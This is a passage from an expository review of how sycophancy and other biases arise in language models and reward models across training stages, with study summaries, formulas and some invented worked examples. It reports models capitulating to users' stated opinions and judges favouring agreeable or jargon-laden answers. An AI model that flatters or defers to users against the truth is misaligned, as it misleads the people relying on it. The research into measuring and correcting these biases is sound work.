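| Tülu 3 8B | 3 | 44 | 85 | 19 |
| Tülu 3 70B | −1 | 69 | 98 | 44 |

Tülu 3 8B's own preference-stage checkpoint removes 85% of the remaining error, compared with 19% for the best sibling. The results for the factual claims were similar.

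The DPO column isn't very surprising on its own, since that checkpoint is nearly the finished model. But closeness in training can't be the whole explanation, because neighbouring pretraining checkpoints are close too, and in the OLMo, Apertus and SmolLM3 lineages, using one to predict the next typically removed only 1% to 13% of the error. The map keeps changing during pretraining and settles in post-training, differently for each recipe. The maps of the released OLMo-3 Instruct and Think models have little in common, even though Instruct starts from the Think recipe's SFT checkpoint.

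The phrase "set in post-training" still needs a qualification. In the three training histories that Huang and Cai break down in detail, a pretraining checkpoint's unpressured answers alone could explain as much as 30% to 45% of the variation in the released model's map. We can therefore partly see early on which stories are shaky, but we can't tell from the base model how the finished model will respond to pressure beyond that.

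The kind of post-training also matters. Five experimental versions of OLMo-3 7B were trained with reinforcement learning directly on the base model, without SFT. For these versions, the base model's map, pooled across all kinds of pressure, removed between 33% and 94% of the remaining error. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning stays closer to the starting model than SFT does.

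Huang and Cai tried to pick out the fifth of the stories on which Tülu 3 70B yields most. They correctly identified 90% of them using its own DPO checkpoint and 50% using a sibling model, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing. A list of weak spots drawn up for one Llama-based assistant is therefore a poor guide for anyone with limited time to test another.

### Why another study finds so little capitulation

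Yao and colleagues found that base models mostly kept their correct answers when the user objected. Huang and Cai found that, in most lineages, models gave in to the user even before post-training. These findings conflict less than they appear to.

The kind of objection probably explains much of the difference. Yao and colleagues mainly tested a bare challenge, while the 0.59 for OLMo-3 7B comes from opinions that name a verdict. Bare challenges scored −0.03 at the same checkpoint and only 0.17 after another 2,000 steps. "Are you sure?" had almost no effect beyond that of the neutral line. Yao and colleagues' base models were also much easier to sway when the user named an alternative.

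They also differ in whose answer the user challenges. Yao and colleagues count only answers that the model chose itself and got right. Huang and Cai plant both verdicts, so whenever the model leans one way on a story, one of the planted verdicts contradicts it. If the model drops that verdict when the user objects, it may be returning to what it would have said anyway. The neutral turn removes some of these returns, but an opposing opinion could easily trigger more.

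The subject also matters. A model can learn that Canberra is the capital of Australia in a way that it can't learn whether a stranger's act was acceptable. On factual claims, capitulation in the OLMo-3 7B base model fell from 0.54 to 0.39. In the Llama 3.1 8B base model, which Yao and colleagues also tested, it was only 0.06. But being correct seems to protect an answer less than one might hope. In the released OLMo-3 7B Instruct, deference on factual claims was 0.42 when the planted verdict was correct and 0.38 when it was incorrect.

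Prompt format also adds noise. Putting the factual conversations into the official chat format lowered capitulation in the OLMo-3 7B base model from 0.39 to 0.26, but raised it in the Llama base model from 0.06 to 0.13. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, avoid this problem by using one format for base and instruction-tuned models across six families, so their conclusions about model size and instruction tuning have only been shown for that format. They don't try to explain why base models favour true answers as firmly as they do.

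Format may also help explain why Gupta and colleagues found almost no flips in four of their five base models, because each base model received exactly the same prompt as its instruct version. They followed one lineage, OLMo-2 7B, through its published stages. Among questions that the model answered correctly without a cue, the share it flipped when given one rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after SFT. The base model had already been trained on billions of tokens of instruction data in mid-training, so instruction data alone didn't produce the flips in this lineage. *Learning to be fooled*, an anonymous 2026 manuscript that Huang and Cai cite, reports that a suggested answer starts to influence OLMo-2 within the first few billion tokens of pretraining. The two results may differ only because a suggestion can shift a model's probabilities long before it changes the top answer.

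### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Following checkpoints shows when a tendency appears, but not what caused it. Finding the cause requires changing one part of training and keeping the rest fixed. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, with a design they call *cross-tuning*. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B, and two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, one originally used for each model, and trained each model on each dataset. Models that share a dataset should end up with similar biases if those biases come from the instruction data, while models that share a base should if the biases come from pretraining.

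The 32 biases tested were cognitive biases, not sycophancy. One of them is anchoring, where an irrelevant number in the question pulls the answer toward it. The anchoring test asks what share of a budget to allocate, either directly or after asking whether the share should be more than 74%. Each bias gets a score from −1 to 1 for how far the version designed to trigger it moves the answer in the expected direction.

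Itzhak and colleagues repeated every combination with three random seeds, which change the order of the training examples and some starting values. That gave 12 models, each with a list of 32 scores. To see which models resemble each other, they used the *silhouette* score:

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

For each model, *a* is its average distance from the other models in its own group, and *b* is its average distance from the models in the other group. The score is close to 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and around 0 when models are about as far from their own group as from the other.

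| Models grouped by | One score per bias | Separate scores for each scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| Instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| Pretrained model | 0.104 | 0.066 |

Grouping by pretrained model does better in both columns. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other people had trained on Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations.

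Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of these biases. The comparison supports them, but the scores are small. A silhouette of 0.104 means that models with the same base were only about a tenth closer to one another than to the rest. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, so the effect attributed to pretraining includes any effect of those differences. The training method, LoRA, adjusts a limited set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, which could favour the base model's influence. That objection doesn't apply to the Llama and Mistral models, which were fully fine-tuned.

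The biases were barely visible in the base models. On a test of whether a model judges a valid argument by how believable its conclusion is, the OLMo base scored 0.04 and the T5 base −0.03. After each model's original fine-tuning, they scored −0.32 and 0.50. In the swapped models, most built on OLMo stayed negative on this kind of test and most built on T5 stayed positive. If pretraining contributed to the biases, it did so by making each model more likely to develop a bias in one direction, which testing the base model alone would not have revealed.

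This result and Huang and Cai's finding that models from the same base yield on quite different questions come from different scales of measurement, so they conflict less than they seem to. Itzhak and colleagues compare broad profiles over 32 biases. When they score each scenario separately, the base model's advantage over the instruction data shrinks from almost fourfold to about twofold. Huang and Cai work at a finer scale still, one question at a time, after removing whatever the unpressured answers predict. Their models had also been through far heavier post-training, including preference training, which none of Itzhak and colleagues' own 12 models had. The base model could well determine the general character of a bias, while the post-training recipe determines where it appears.

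In Itzhak and colleagues' experiment, some biases were close to zero with one random seed and large with another. Even averaged over three seeds, the scores correlated at only 0.49 (OLMo) and 0.59 (T5) with those of the original fully fine-tuned models. Huang and Cai had one released run of each recipe, so some of the difference between siblings in the item maps may come from chance. Training one recipe several times would show whether runs of the same recipe also yield on different questions.

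### What the base model represents

A base model might represent sycophancy internally without behaving sycophantically. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for such a representation in the internal activity of OLMo-3 7B. They prompted 17 pretraining checkpoints with descriptions of a character called Alex, who was either sycophantic or the opposite, and had each checkpoint continue the text. Subtracting the average activity for the non-sycophantic Alex from the average for the sycophantic one gives a direction, or *persona vector*. Adding this vector to the model's activity while it writes should make its text more sycophantic.

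A usable vector for agreement with the user existed after 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. It may have existed sooner, but earlier checkpoints couldn't write coherently enough for anyone to extract one. Vectors extracted from base checkpoints also worked on the finished assistant, although the direction kept shifting during pretraining. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, where 1 would mean the same direction. The results were broadly similar in Apertus 8B, whose first available checkpoint comes 1.4% of the way through pretraining.

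Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates the persona and that post-training only adjusts how strongly it is expressed. That is a little too strong for agreement with the user. Web text is full of flatterers, so a model that predicts it well has to be able to write like one. The vector shows that the model can portray a sycophant when steered to, but not how often it acts like one without steering.

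Gupta and colleagues asked a narrower question, whether a base model's activity as it reads a prompt already predicts whether its instruct version will give in. They noted which questions the instruct model changed its answer on and trained a probe to recognise them from the base model's activity. Since these questions may just be harder, they also ran the same probe on prompts without the cue and looked at the difference. They scored the probes by how often they ranked a question where the instruct model changed its answer above one where it kept its answer, so 0.5 is chance.

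A user's suggested answer raised this score by 0.17, while five other kinds of cue, including irrelevant facts and misleading examples, raised it by 0.03 on average. Of the cues tested, an explicit opinion from the user therefore left the clearest trace before post-training, which agrees with the deference that other studies find in base models. When Huang and Cai added the base model's internal activity to their predictions, the error fell by another 7% to 18% for the OLMo-3 and Llama 3.1 8B families. However, activity from unrelated models sometimes helped nearly as much, so this is weak evidence that a base model contains the particular weaknesses of the models trained from it.

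### A preference stage without sycophantic data

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, challenge OLMo-3 7B on its own answers and find that giving in emerges at the preference stage, with DPO. Huang and Cai see a large rise in sycophancy in the same model long before that, then a fall along the Instruct recipe. A likely reason for the difference is again that Huang and Cai use planted answers rather than the model's own. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that DPO made the model *harder* to steer toward sycophancy. This needn't conflict with Blank and colleagues' result, because a model can resist an artificial push toward flattery and still back down when a user objects.

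Blank and colleagues also tested whether DPO itself caused the sycophancy. They trained the SFT checkpoint with six other methods that, like DPO, learn from both good and bad examples. All six produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO did.

They also could not trace the sycophancy to specific examples in the data. They used a probe to identify the examples most responsible, but removing up to 60,000 of them barely reduced sycophancy, although the same procedure worked well against other unwanted behaviours. They then selected the subsets that looked most likely to teach sycophancy. Training on these made models more sycophantic when the data came from Tulu 2.5, an older, general preference dataset, but made no meaningful difference with the kind of data OLMo-3 uses.

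That data follows an approach called delta learning, in which the preferred answer generally comes from a stronger model than the rejected one. Such pairs can be made without anyone rewarding agreement. As the paper's title suggests, the tendency seems to pass from the teacher model to the student through examples that look neutral, so filtering the pairs for flattery would not have prevented it. A tendency that first appears at the preference stage may therefore come from another model, just as one that first appears at SFT may.

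## Reward models built on different base models

A reward model could also carry a taste into the preference stage, because it usually starts from a language model and may keep some of that model's tastes. If reward models built on different base models but trained on the same labels give consistently different scores, the labels can't be the reason. Christian and colleagues ran this experiment after two existing reward models had scored love and freedom differently.

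### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had used *exhaustive token search* to find that disagreement. They have a reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer to the question about the greatest thing ever. Gemma 2 has about 256,000 tokens and Llama 3 about 128,000, including word fragments, emoji and bits of computer code. Because every token is scored, sorting the scores gives the best and worst one-token answers with certainty. The search is impractical for longer answers, since Llama 3's vocabulary allows more than 16 billion two-token answers.

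The ten reward models came from near the top of the RewardBench leaderboard. Four were based on Gemma 2 and six on versions of Llama 3. Two of the models came from the same developer. The Gemma-based one gave its highest score to "LOVE", and the Llama-based one gave its highest to "freedom". But the Llama-based model scored "LOVE" nearly as high, ranking it fourth behind three spellings of "freedom", with 3.25 against 3.36 for the top spelling.

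At that point the evidence for an effect of the base model was weak. Whether two reward models shared a base model explained about 27% of the variation in how closely their rankings agreed. But when the researchers included leaderboard position in the analysis, leaderboard position explained most of the variation and the base model added little. The researchers couldn't properly separate the two effects with these ten models, because the three highest-ranked ones all used Gemma 2 27B.

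### Agency and communion in ten reward models

In the 2026 study, Christian and colleagues gave ten leading reward models their 54 positive and negative questions and compared how the models ranked 263 words for agency or communion. On the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. Both differences reversed on the negative questions.

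The effect sizes were between 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations, which psychologists call medium. If the ranks followed bell curves, a randomly chosen Llama-based result would rank agency words higher than a randomly chosen Gemma-based one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

The Llama-based models prefer agency only relative to the Gemma-based models. Their top ten answers still included more communion words than agency words, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words in their top ten.

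The researchers repeated the test with a dictionary of moral terms. On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed on the negative questions. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same model family ranked the words higher whether the question asked for the best thing or the worst. That looks more like a bias toward certain words than a moral view, so the results for agency, communion and care are better evidence about values.

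### Following the difference back to the language models

If the reward models inherited this difference, the language models they were built on should show it too. The word probabilities of the pretrained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B already differed in this way, and Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the instruction-tuned versions.

They also wanted to search the whole vocabulary for the largest differences between two language models. The logarithm of the ratio between the models' probabilities is the obvious measure, since it is the implicit reward that would turn one model into the other. But it gives enormous values to junk that neither model would ever write. Their solution is the *mixture-weighted log-ratio*, which multiplies the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

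$$\text{MWLR} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

Here *p* is the probability Gemma gives a token and *q* is the probability Llama gives it. With some invented probabilities:

| Answer | Gemma (*p*) | Llama (*q*) | Log-ratio | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 0.05 | 0.40 | 2.08 | 0.47 |
| Love | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.10 | −0.44 |
| A stray piece of code | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁸ | 9.21 | 0.00000005 |

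By the plain log-ratio, the piece of code is the most "Llama-like" answer of the three. After weighting, it hardly counts.

To check the measure, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B until it answered such questions with one of ten words about authority, including "obedience" and "duty". When they compared the altered model with the original, using the prompt format from training, all ten words ranked highest. A change that drastic is easy to detect, so the check doesn't show how well the measure detects subtle ones.

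For the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, the measure placed "Freedom" at Llama's end of the list and "Love" next to last at Gemma's end, just ahead of a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, at sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters. However, the list doesn't divide fully into agency and communion, since Llama's end also has the tokens "Friend" and "Har", which could well be the beginnings of "Friendship" and "Harmony".

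The gap mostly grew with model size. In comparisons with Llama 3.2 3B, the score for "Freedom" rose from 0.50 to 0.83 to 1.29 as the Gemma model grew from 2 to 9 to 27 billion parameters. Llama's probability was the same each time, so the larger Gemma models must have assigned "Freedom" lower probabilities. This may reflect a weaker preference for "Freedom", or only that the larger models concentrate more probability on their top answer. A model that puts nearly all its probability on "Love" has little left for any other word. These models were tuned, and post-training tends to increase this concentration.

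### Same labels, different base

The ten leaderboard models differed in their labels, training recipes and sizes as well as their base models. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, with identical settings. They used the Skywork dataset, which had about 77,000 labelled pairs, and samples of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from the Unified Feedback dataset. Each run went through its pairs twice.

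With the Skywork labels, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start, narrowed over about the first 4,000 steps, and then stopped narrowing. The models moved toward each other, as expected. The Gemma-based one raised its score for "choice" and lowered "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based one raised "families" and lowered "accuracy". At 16 pairs per step, 4,000 steps cover 64,000 pairs, so the gap stopped narrowing before the models had trained on all the labels once, and going through the same labels again didn't narrow it further.

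Across separate runs, the gap between Gemma and Llama shrank as the number of preference pairs grew, and closing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs. The choice of dataset made little difference.

I would treat 100,000 as a rough figure for these two models, not as a rule. 

The researchers fixed the random seeds, so the runs don't show how much the gap would vary by chance. Like Itzhak and colleagues, they also trained with LoRA, which may increase the base model's influence.

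The figure does not hold for a third base model. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one. Its gap to the Llama-based model didn't narrow during training on Skywork, and after more than 100,000 pairs of Unified Feedback it still differed from both of the others. The labels alone therefore did not determine how strongly each model favoured communion.

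Another group trained two reward models on more than 630,000 pairs, one built on Gemma and one on Llama, and a gap remains between these too. But the group's training method is designed to preserve the language model's ability to generate text, and this may also preserve its leanings. Christian and colleagues didn't test that explanation. The "LOVE" and "freedom" models of 2025 belong to the same series, so the gap between them, which started this research, may be larger than ordinary training would produce.

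### Does the difference come from pretraining?

Every reward model in the controlled experiment started from an instruction-tuned model, so the gap could have come from Google's and Meta's different post-training. The pretrained versions already showed the same difference, which largely answers this objection. But this check doesn't show how much of the reward models' gap comes from pretraining and how much post-training added. Finding out would require training reward models directly on the pretrained versions and giving them the same word test.

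"Pretraining" is also a broad label here, because Gemma and Llama differ in architecture, size and vocabulary as well as training text. Nobody has traced the preference for "Freedom" to particular documents.

The check does not address the use of one-word answers. Preference datasets consist mostly of much longer replies, so the labels provide little evidence about whether "Love" beats "Freedom" as a complete answer. The base model's influence should be strongest in such cases. Some of the scores are strange. By the end of training on Skywork, the Qwen-based model's highest-scoring answer to the "greatest thing ever" was "ERCHANTABILITY", a fragment of a word from software licences. In the 2025 study, Christian and colleagues used an optimisation method to search for high-scoring answers of several tokens and found similar patterns. This is somewhat reassuring, but those answers were still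 not ordinary replies.

### White lies about a cake

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), also published as *Inside You Are Many Wolves*, found a similar persistence without using the one-word format. In its stories, somebody who has baked a cake asks another person, the speaker, how it tasted. The story gives the speaker's real opinion as one to five stars, and the model chooses what the speaker would say from eight options, such as a blunt verdict or a softened one like "not amazing".

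The researchers used these choices to estimate three weights in a model of polite speech that psychologists had developed for people. The weights are for conveying the truth, making the listener feel good, and appearing honest or kind.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, both instruction-tuned, on each of two preference datasets with each of two methods, DPO and the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, for eight combinations in all. The weights moved most in the first quarter of preference training. Models trained on UltraFeedback put more weight on the truth than those trained on Anthropic's human labels, but Qwen put more weight on it than Llama under both datasets and both methods.

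Murthy and colleagues conclude that the base model may matter more than the dataset or the method. The PPO half of the experiment tests this only weakly, because every PPO run used the same reward model, ArmoRM. The dataset could therefore affect the result only indirectly, for instance through the earlier fine-tuning on preferred answers. Under PPO, the measure of how much the speaker wants to seem truthful rather than kind converged near 0.7 for both models on both datasets, whereas under DPO it went almost to 1 for Qwen and stayed lower for Llama. The shared reward model may have caused this convergence, and ArmoRM is itself built on Llama 3. As with the reward models, the starting points were instruction-tuned, so the differences can't be credited to pretraining alone.

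### Familiar wording, confidence and agreement

Reward models may also inherit a preference for fluent, long or agreeable answers from their base models, but the evidence for this is patchier than for a preference for love over freedom.

Of the preferences reward models might get from their base models, the one for familiar wording has the best case. In the 2025 study, more common English words tended to get higher scores. After the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, the effect remained in eight of the ten reward models for the "worst thing" question, but in only two for the "best thing" question. The researchers suspect that the effect comes from the base model. However, the reward models could also have learned it from the raters' labels, and the study didn't compare the scores with the base models' own probabilities.

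In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had reward models rank whole replies from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models built on a given base model ranked that model's replies slightly higher than other reward models did. This held for both preference datasets used in training. Some of the effect must come from post-training, because reward models built on Tülu 3 ranked Tülu's replies higher than those built on Llama 3.1 Instruct did, and both base models start from the same pretrained Llama.

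For agreement and confidence, *One Bias After Another* allows a rough comparison, because three of its reward models share a training pipeline, Skywork's second version, but have different bases. A fourth comes from the Allen Institute and uses Llama 3.1 8B, like one of the Skywork models. The middle column covers questions that the reward model got right until a user suggested a wrong answer:

| Reward model | Followed the wrong suggestion (%) | Confidence matched correctness (correlation) |
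|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 31 | 0.35 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 24 | 0.18 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 43 | 0.07 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 58 | 0.27 |

The two Llama-based models are far apart on agreement with the user, while the two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models are close, so the developer's recipe seems to matter more than the base for this preference. The last column shows whether a reward model prefers "confidence: high" on the questions it gets right. In that column, the two Llama-based models are closer to each other than to the Qwen-based ones. These results suggest that whether the recipe or the base matters more may depend on the preference, but four models are only weak evidence.

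How a reward model treats length seems to depend on how it was trained. An older reward model in the same study rewarded padding, while several newer ones, whose developers had chosen their data to avoid this, penalised it.

### Accuracy

The choice of base model also affects how often a reward model picks the better answer. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models from 40 chat models on the same small collection of labels. Within each size group, the best base beat the usual choice, a Llama 3 model, by 3% to 14%. Models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families did consistently well.

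They also compared the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B with several post-trained versions of it. These are the resulting reward models' accuracies on RewardBench:

| Starting model | Easier chat (%) | Harder chat (%) | Safety (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained Llama 3.1 8B | 93.9 | 53.7 | 64.7 | 72.9 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 95.3 | 70.8 | 84.9 | 84.2 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 94.7 | 69.1 | 82.3 | 81.6 |
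| Tülu 3, final version | 93.3 | 65.6 | 83.5 | 80.2 |

Starting from the pretrained model hardly reduced accuracy on the easier chat questions, but reduced it greatly on the harder ones, to barely above chance. Models from later stages of post-training were slightly worse starting points. Malik and colleagues, who used far more labels and a different test, found no such decline. Their reward models scored 68.2 when built on the SFT version of Tülu 3 and 68.7 when built on either later version. The pretrained Llama was again the worst starting point, at 64.9.

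How much the base matters depends on the skill. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from several bases on two sets of labels, and the best run for each combination gave these accuracies:

| Base model | Facts, Tülu labels (%) | Facts, Skywork labels (%) | Maths, Tülu labels (%) | Maths, Skywork labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 74.3 | 62.9 | 62.3 | 60.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 75.4 | 62.5 | 63.9 | 66.7 |
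| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 69.1 | 60.6 | 64.5 | 71.6 |

Switching the preference labels changes accuracy at spotting factual errors by 8 to 13 points, more than switching the base model does. In mathematics, with the Skywork labels, switching the base model changes accuracy by up to 11 points. The effects of labels and base model probably vary at least as much from one preference to another.

### When both models lean the same way

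A reward model's accuracy on a benchmark is a poor guide to how well it will train a language model. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training. A reward model built on the same checkpoint raised the average to 60.4. One built on Llama 3.1 Instruct raised it only to 54.5, even though it had scored five points higher on their benchmark.

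This gives developers a practical reason to use the same lineage for the language model and its reward model. A leaning inherited from that lineage then affects both the starting model and the reward. Suppose the language model starts with odds of four to one for "Love" over "Freedom", and the reward model has inherited a half-point lead for "Love" that no rater asked for. If β, the weight on the penalty for moving away from the starting model, is 1, ideal preference training raises the odds to 6.6 to one. If β is 0.1, the odds rise to nearly 600 to one. Christian and colleagues point out that loosening this penalty can't remove a bias that is also in the reward. They never trained a language model with their reward models, so the size of the combined effect in practice is unknown.

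## Detecting and correcting the inherited tastes

Developers have to compare the preferences of both a language model and its reward model with people's at every stage of training, because comparing the two models with each other can't reveal a preference they share. If people have the same preference, the model may be right; otherwise, the stage at which the preference appears suggests what to change.

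### A test for one feature

The methods of the earlier studies combine into a procedure:

1. Write pairs of answers to the same question that differ in one feature only, such as jargon, and check that both answers are equally correct.
2. Ask several people which answer in each pair is better, without telling them what the pairs are testing.
3. Give the same pairs to the base model, each later checkpoint and the reward model. Show the language models each pair in both orders, and first check that they can tell a real answer from scrambled words.
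4. For each model, take the percentage of pairs in which it chose the answer with the feature and subtract the percentage in which people did. The difference is the model's *excess* preference.

Suppose 200 pairs about jargon gave these results (the numbers are invented):

| | Chose the answer with jargon (%) | Excess over people (points) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 25 | – |
| Base model | 27 | 2 |
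| After SFT | 41 | 16 |
| After preference training | 43 | 18 |
| Reward model built on the SFT checkpoint | 48 | 23 |

With 200 pairs, a difference of less than about nine points could easily be chance. The base model's excess and the seven-point difference between the SFT checkpoint and the reward model are both that small, but the 14-point jump at SFT is probably not chance. There is therefore no reason in these results to suspect the preference labels, and the example answers used in SFT are the first thing to examine.

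Similar percentages can hide disagreement. Here, people chose jargon in 50 of the 200 pairs, and the base model chose it in 54. If only 20 of those pairs are the same, the two disagree on 64 pairs, or 32%. It also helps to record how strongly each model prefers its choice, as well as the choice itself, for the same reason that the effects of a cue are best compared where preferences are equally strong.

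Finding no excess bias in a base model doesn't entirely rule out pretraining as a cause, because Itzhak and colleagues found that the base can still influence which biases appear after fine-tuning. Separating the effect of the base from that of the labels requires training reward models on at least two bases with at least two sets of labels.

### Flattery, fluff and fog

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, ran much of this test on reward models and on language models acting as judges. They chose five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They call an answer vague if it touches on many aspects of a topic without saying anything specific about them.

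A language model asked to add jargon to an answer may change other things as well. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o add the feature to each answer and then remove it, and they compared the two rewrites because any general effect of rewriting should appear in both. They made 100 pairs for each feature and took the majority view of three people on each pair. Judging vagueness needed expert knowledge, so the three people for that feature were the researchers themselves.

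The four reward models were all trained on the same Skywork preference data. On average, they disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. They chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the answer with jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9%. They disagreed with the majority on more than 50% of the jargon pairs, about the rate expected if their choices were unrelated to people's.

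A strong preference wasn't always a bias. The reward models chose the structured answer 89.5% of the time, but people chose it about as often, and the two disagreed less on structure than on any other feature. On sycophancy, the reward models chose the agreeable answer slightly less often than people did, but disagreed with them on about 40% of pairs. The three judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the agreeable answer about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it roughly 50% of the time.

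Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 training pairs to see whether the reward models could have learned these preferences from their labels. The labels favoured the structured answer in 65.5% of pairs where only one answer was structured, but favoured the answer with jargon in just 54.4% of pairs where only one contained it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, those rates correspond to score differences of 0.64 and 0.18 points, so the labels contain only a weak signal in favour of jargon.

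On the rewritten test pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models exaggerate small imbalances in their training data. That is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the labels from that of pretraining, because all four reward models share one set of labels and no base model was tested on the pairs. The jargon result also has a possible benign explanation. Jargon may accompany expertise in ordinary answers, which would explain why the labels slightly favour it, and a reward model could carry that preference over to test pairs in which the jargon adds nothing.

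### Training against the feature

Their remedy is *counterfactual data augmentation*. They take training pairs in which neither answer has the feature, have GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and keep the original label. They then train the reward model further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, in some cases with a few ordinary ones mixed in. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' and people's rates fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. These are the changes for each feature, in percentage points with 95% intervals:

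| | Choosing the answer with the feature | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. The reward models had not favoured structure or sycophancy more than people do, and the training made them favour both less than people do. The method makes this likely because the feature is in the losing answer of every new pair, so the reward model learns to penalise the feature when the aim was to make it ignore the feature. Adding the feature to some of the preferred answers would be a natural correction.

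Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. But GPT-4o wrote both the training rewrites and the test pairs from similar instructions, so the improvement may be smaller for jargon that people write.

Developers also have to know which feature to look for. *RewardExplainer* (2026) automates that search. It derived six suspected biases from 50 pairs scored by one reward model, then built training pairs to counter them, again by altering only the rejected answer.

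### Likelihood bias in judges

An earlier method corrects a judge without any training. Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, defined *likelihood bias* as a judge's tendency to overrate probable text and underrate improbable text, compared with people. Their measure is a rank correlation:

$$\text{BiasScore} = \rho\big(\log P(\text{text} \mid \text{input}),\; \text{judge's score} - \text{human score}\big)$$

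A value of 1 means the judge's overrating rises steadily with likelihood. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B as judges of sentences written from structured data and of grammar corrections. GPT-3.5's probabilities weren't available, so they used Llama's for both models.

The bias was stronger for relevance to the input (0.43 for GPT-3.5) than for fluency (0.26). That makes sense, because fluent text is more probable, but a probable sentence may still leave out much of the input data.

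To reduce the bias, the researchers looked for training examples that were probable and overrated, or improbable and underrated. They put the eight most extreme ones into the judge's prompt with the human scores attached. The comparison was with eight random examples:

| | Bias, random examples | Bias, chosen examples | Agreement with people, random | Agreement with people, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
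| Data to text, GPT-3.5 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Data to text, Llama 2 13B | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Grammar, GPT-3.5 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Grammar, Llama 2 13B | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The agreement columns are needed to interpret the others. If people themselves prefer probable text, a judge that scored at random would get a negative BiasScore, so a judge's score can move towards zero just because the judge gets worse. Here agreement rose as the bias fell. On the grammar task, though, few of the changes were statistically significant. The method is also awkward for long texts because eight examples have to fit in the prompt.

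Newer reward models are sensitive to a narrower kind of familiarity, which is how typical an answer is of a particular language model. *One Bias After Another* measured how much likelier each of 4,800 answers was under one language model than under a panel of others, which removes the effect of text that is likely under every model. Across five reward models and ten language models, the correlation between reward and this relative likelihood averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but for some language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative. The paper doesn't offer a fix, because a model's style is hard to separate from the content of its answers.

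### Subtracting length

Length is easy to measure, so people often correct for it statistically. For a judge's verdicts, one can fit

$$\log \frac{P(A \text{ preferred})}{P(B \text{ preferred})} = \theta + \gamma\,(\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B)$$

and then set the difference in length to zero. AlpacaEval, a benchmark scored by a model judge, publishes a length-controlled win rate based on this idea. As an invented example, suppose a model wins 64% of comparisons with answers that are 100 tokens longer than its rival's, and γ is 0.3 per 100 tokens. The log-odds fall from 0.58 to 0.28, and the corrected win rate is 57%.

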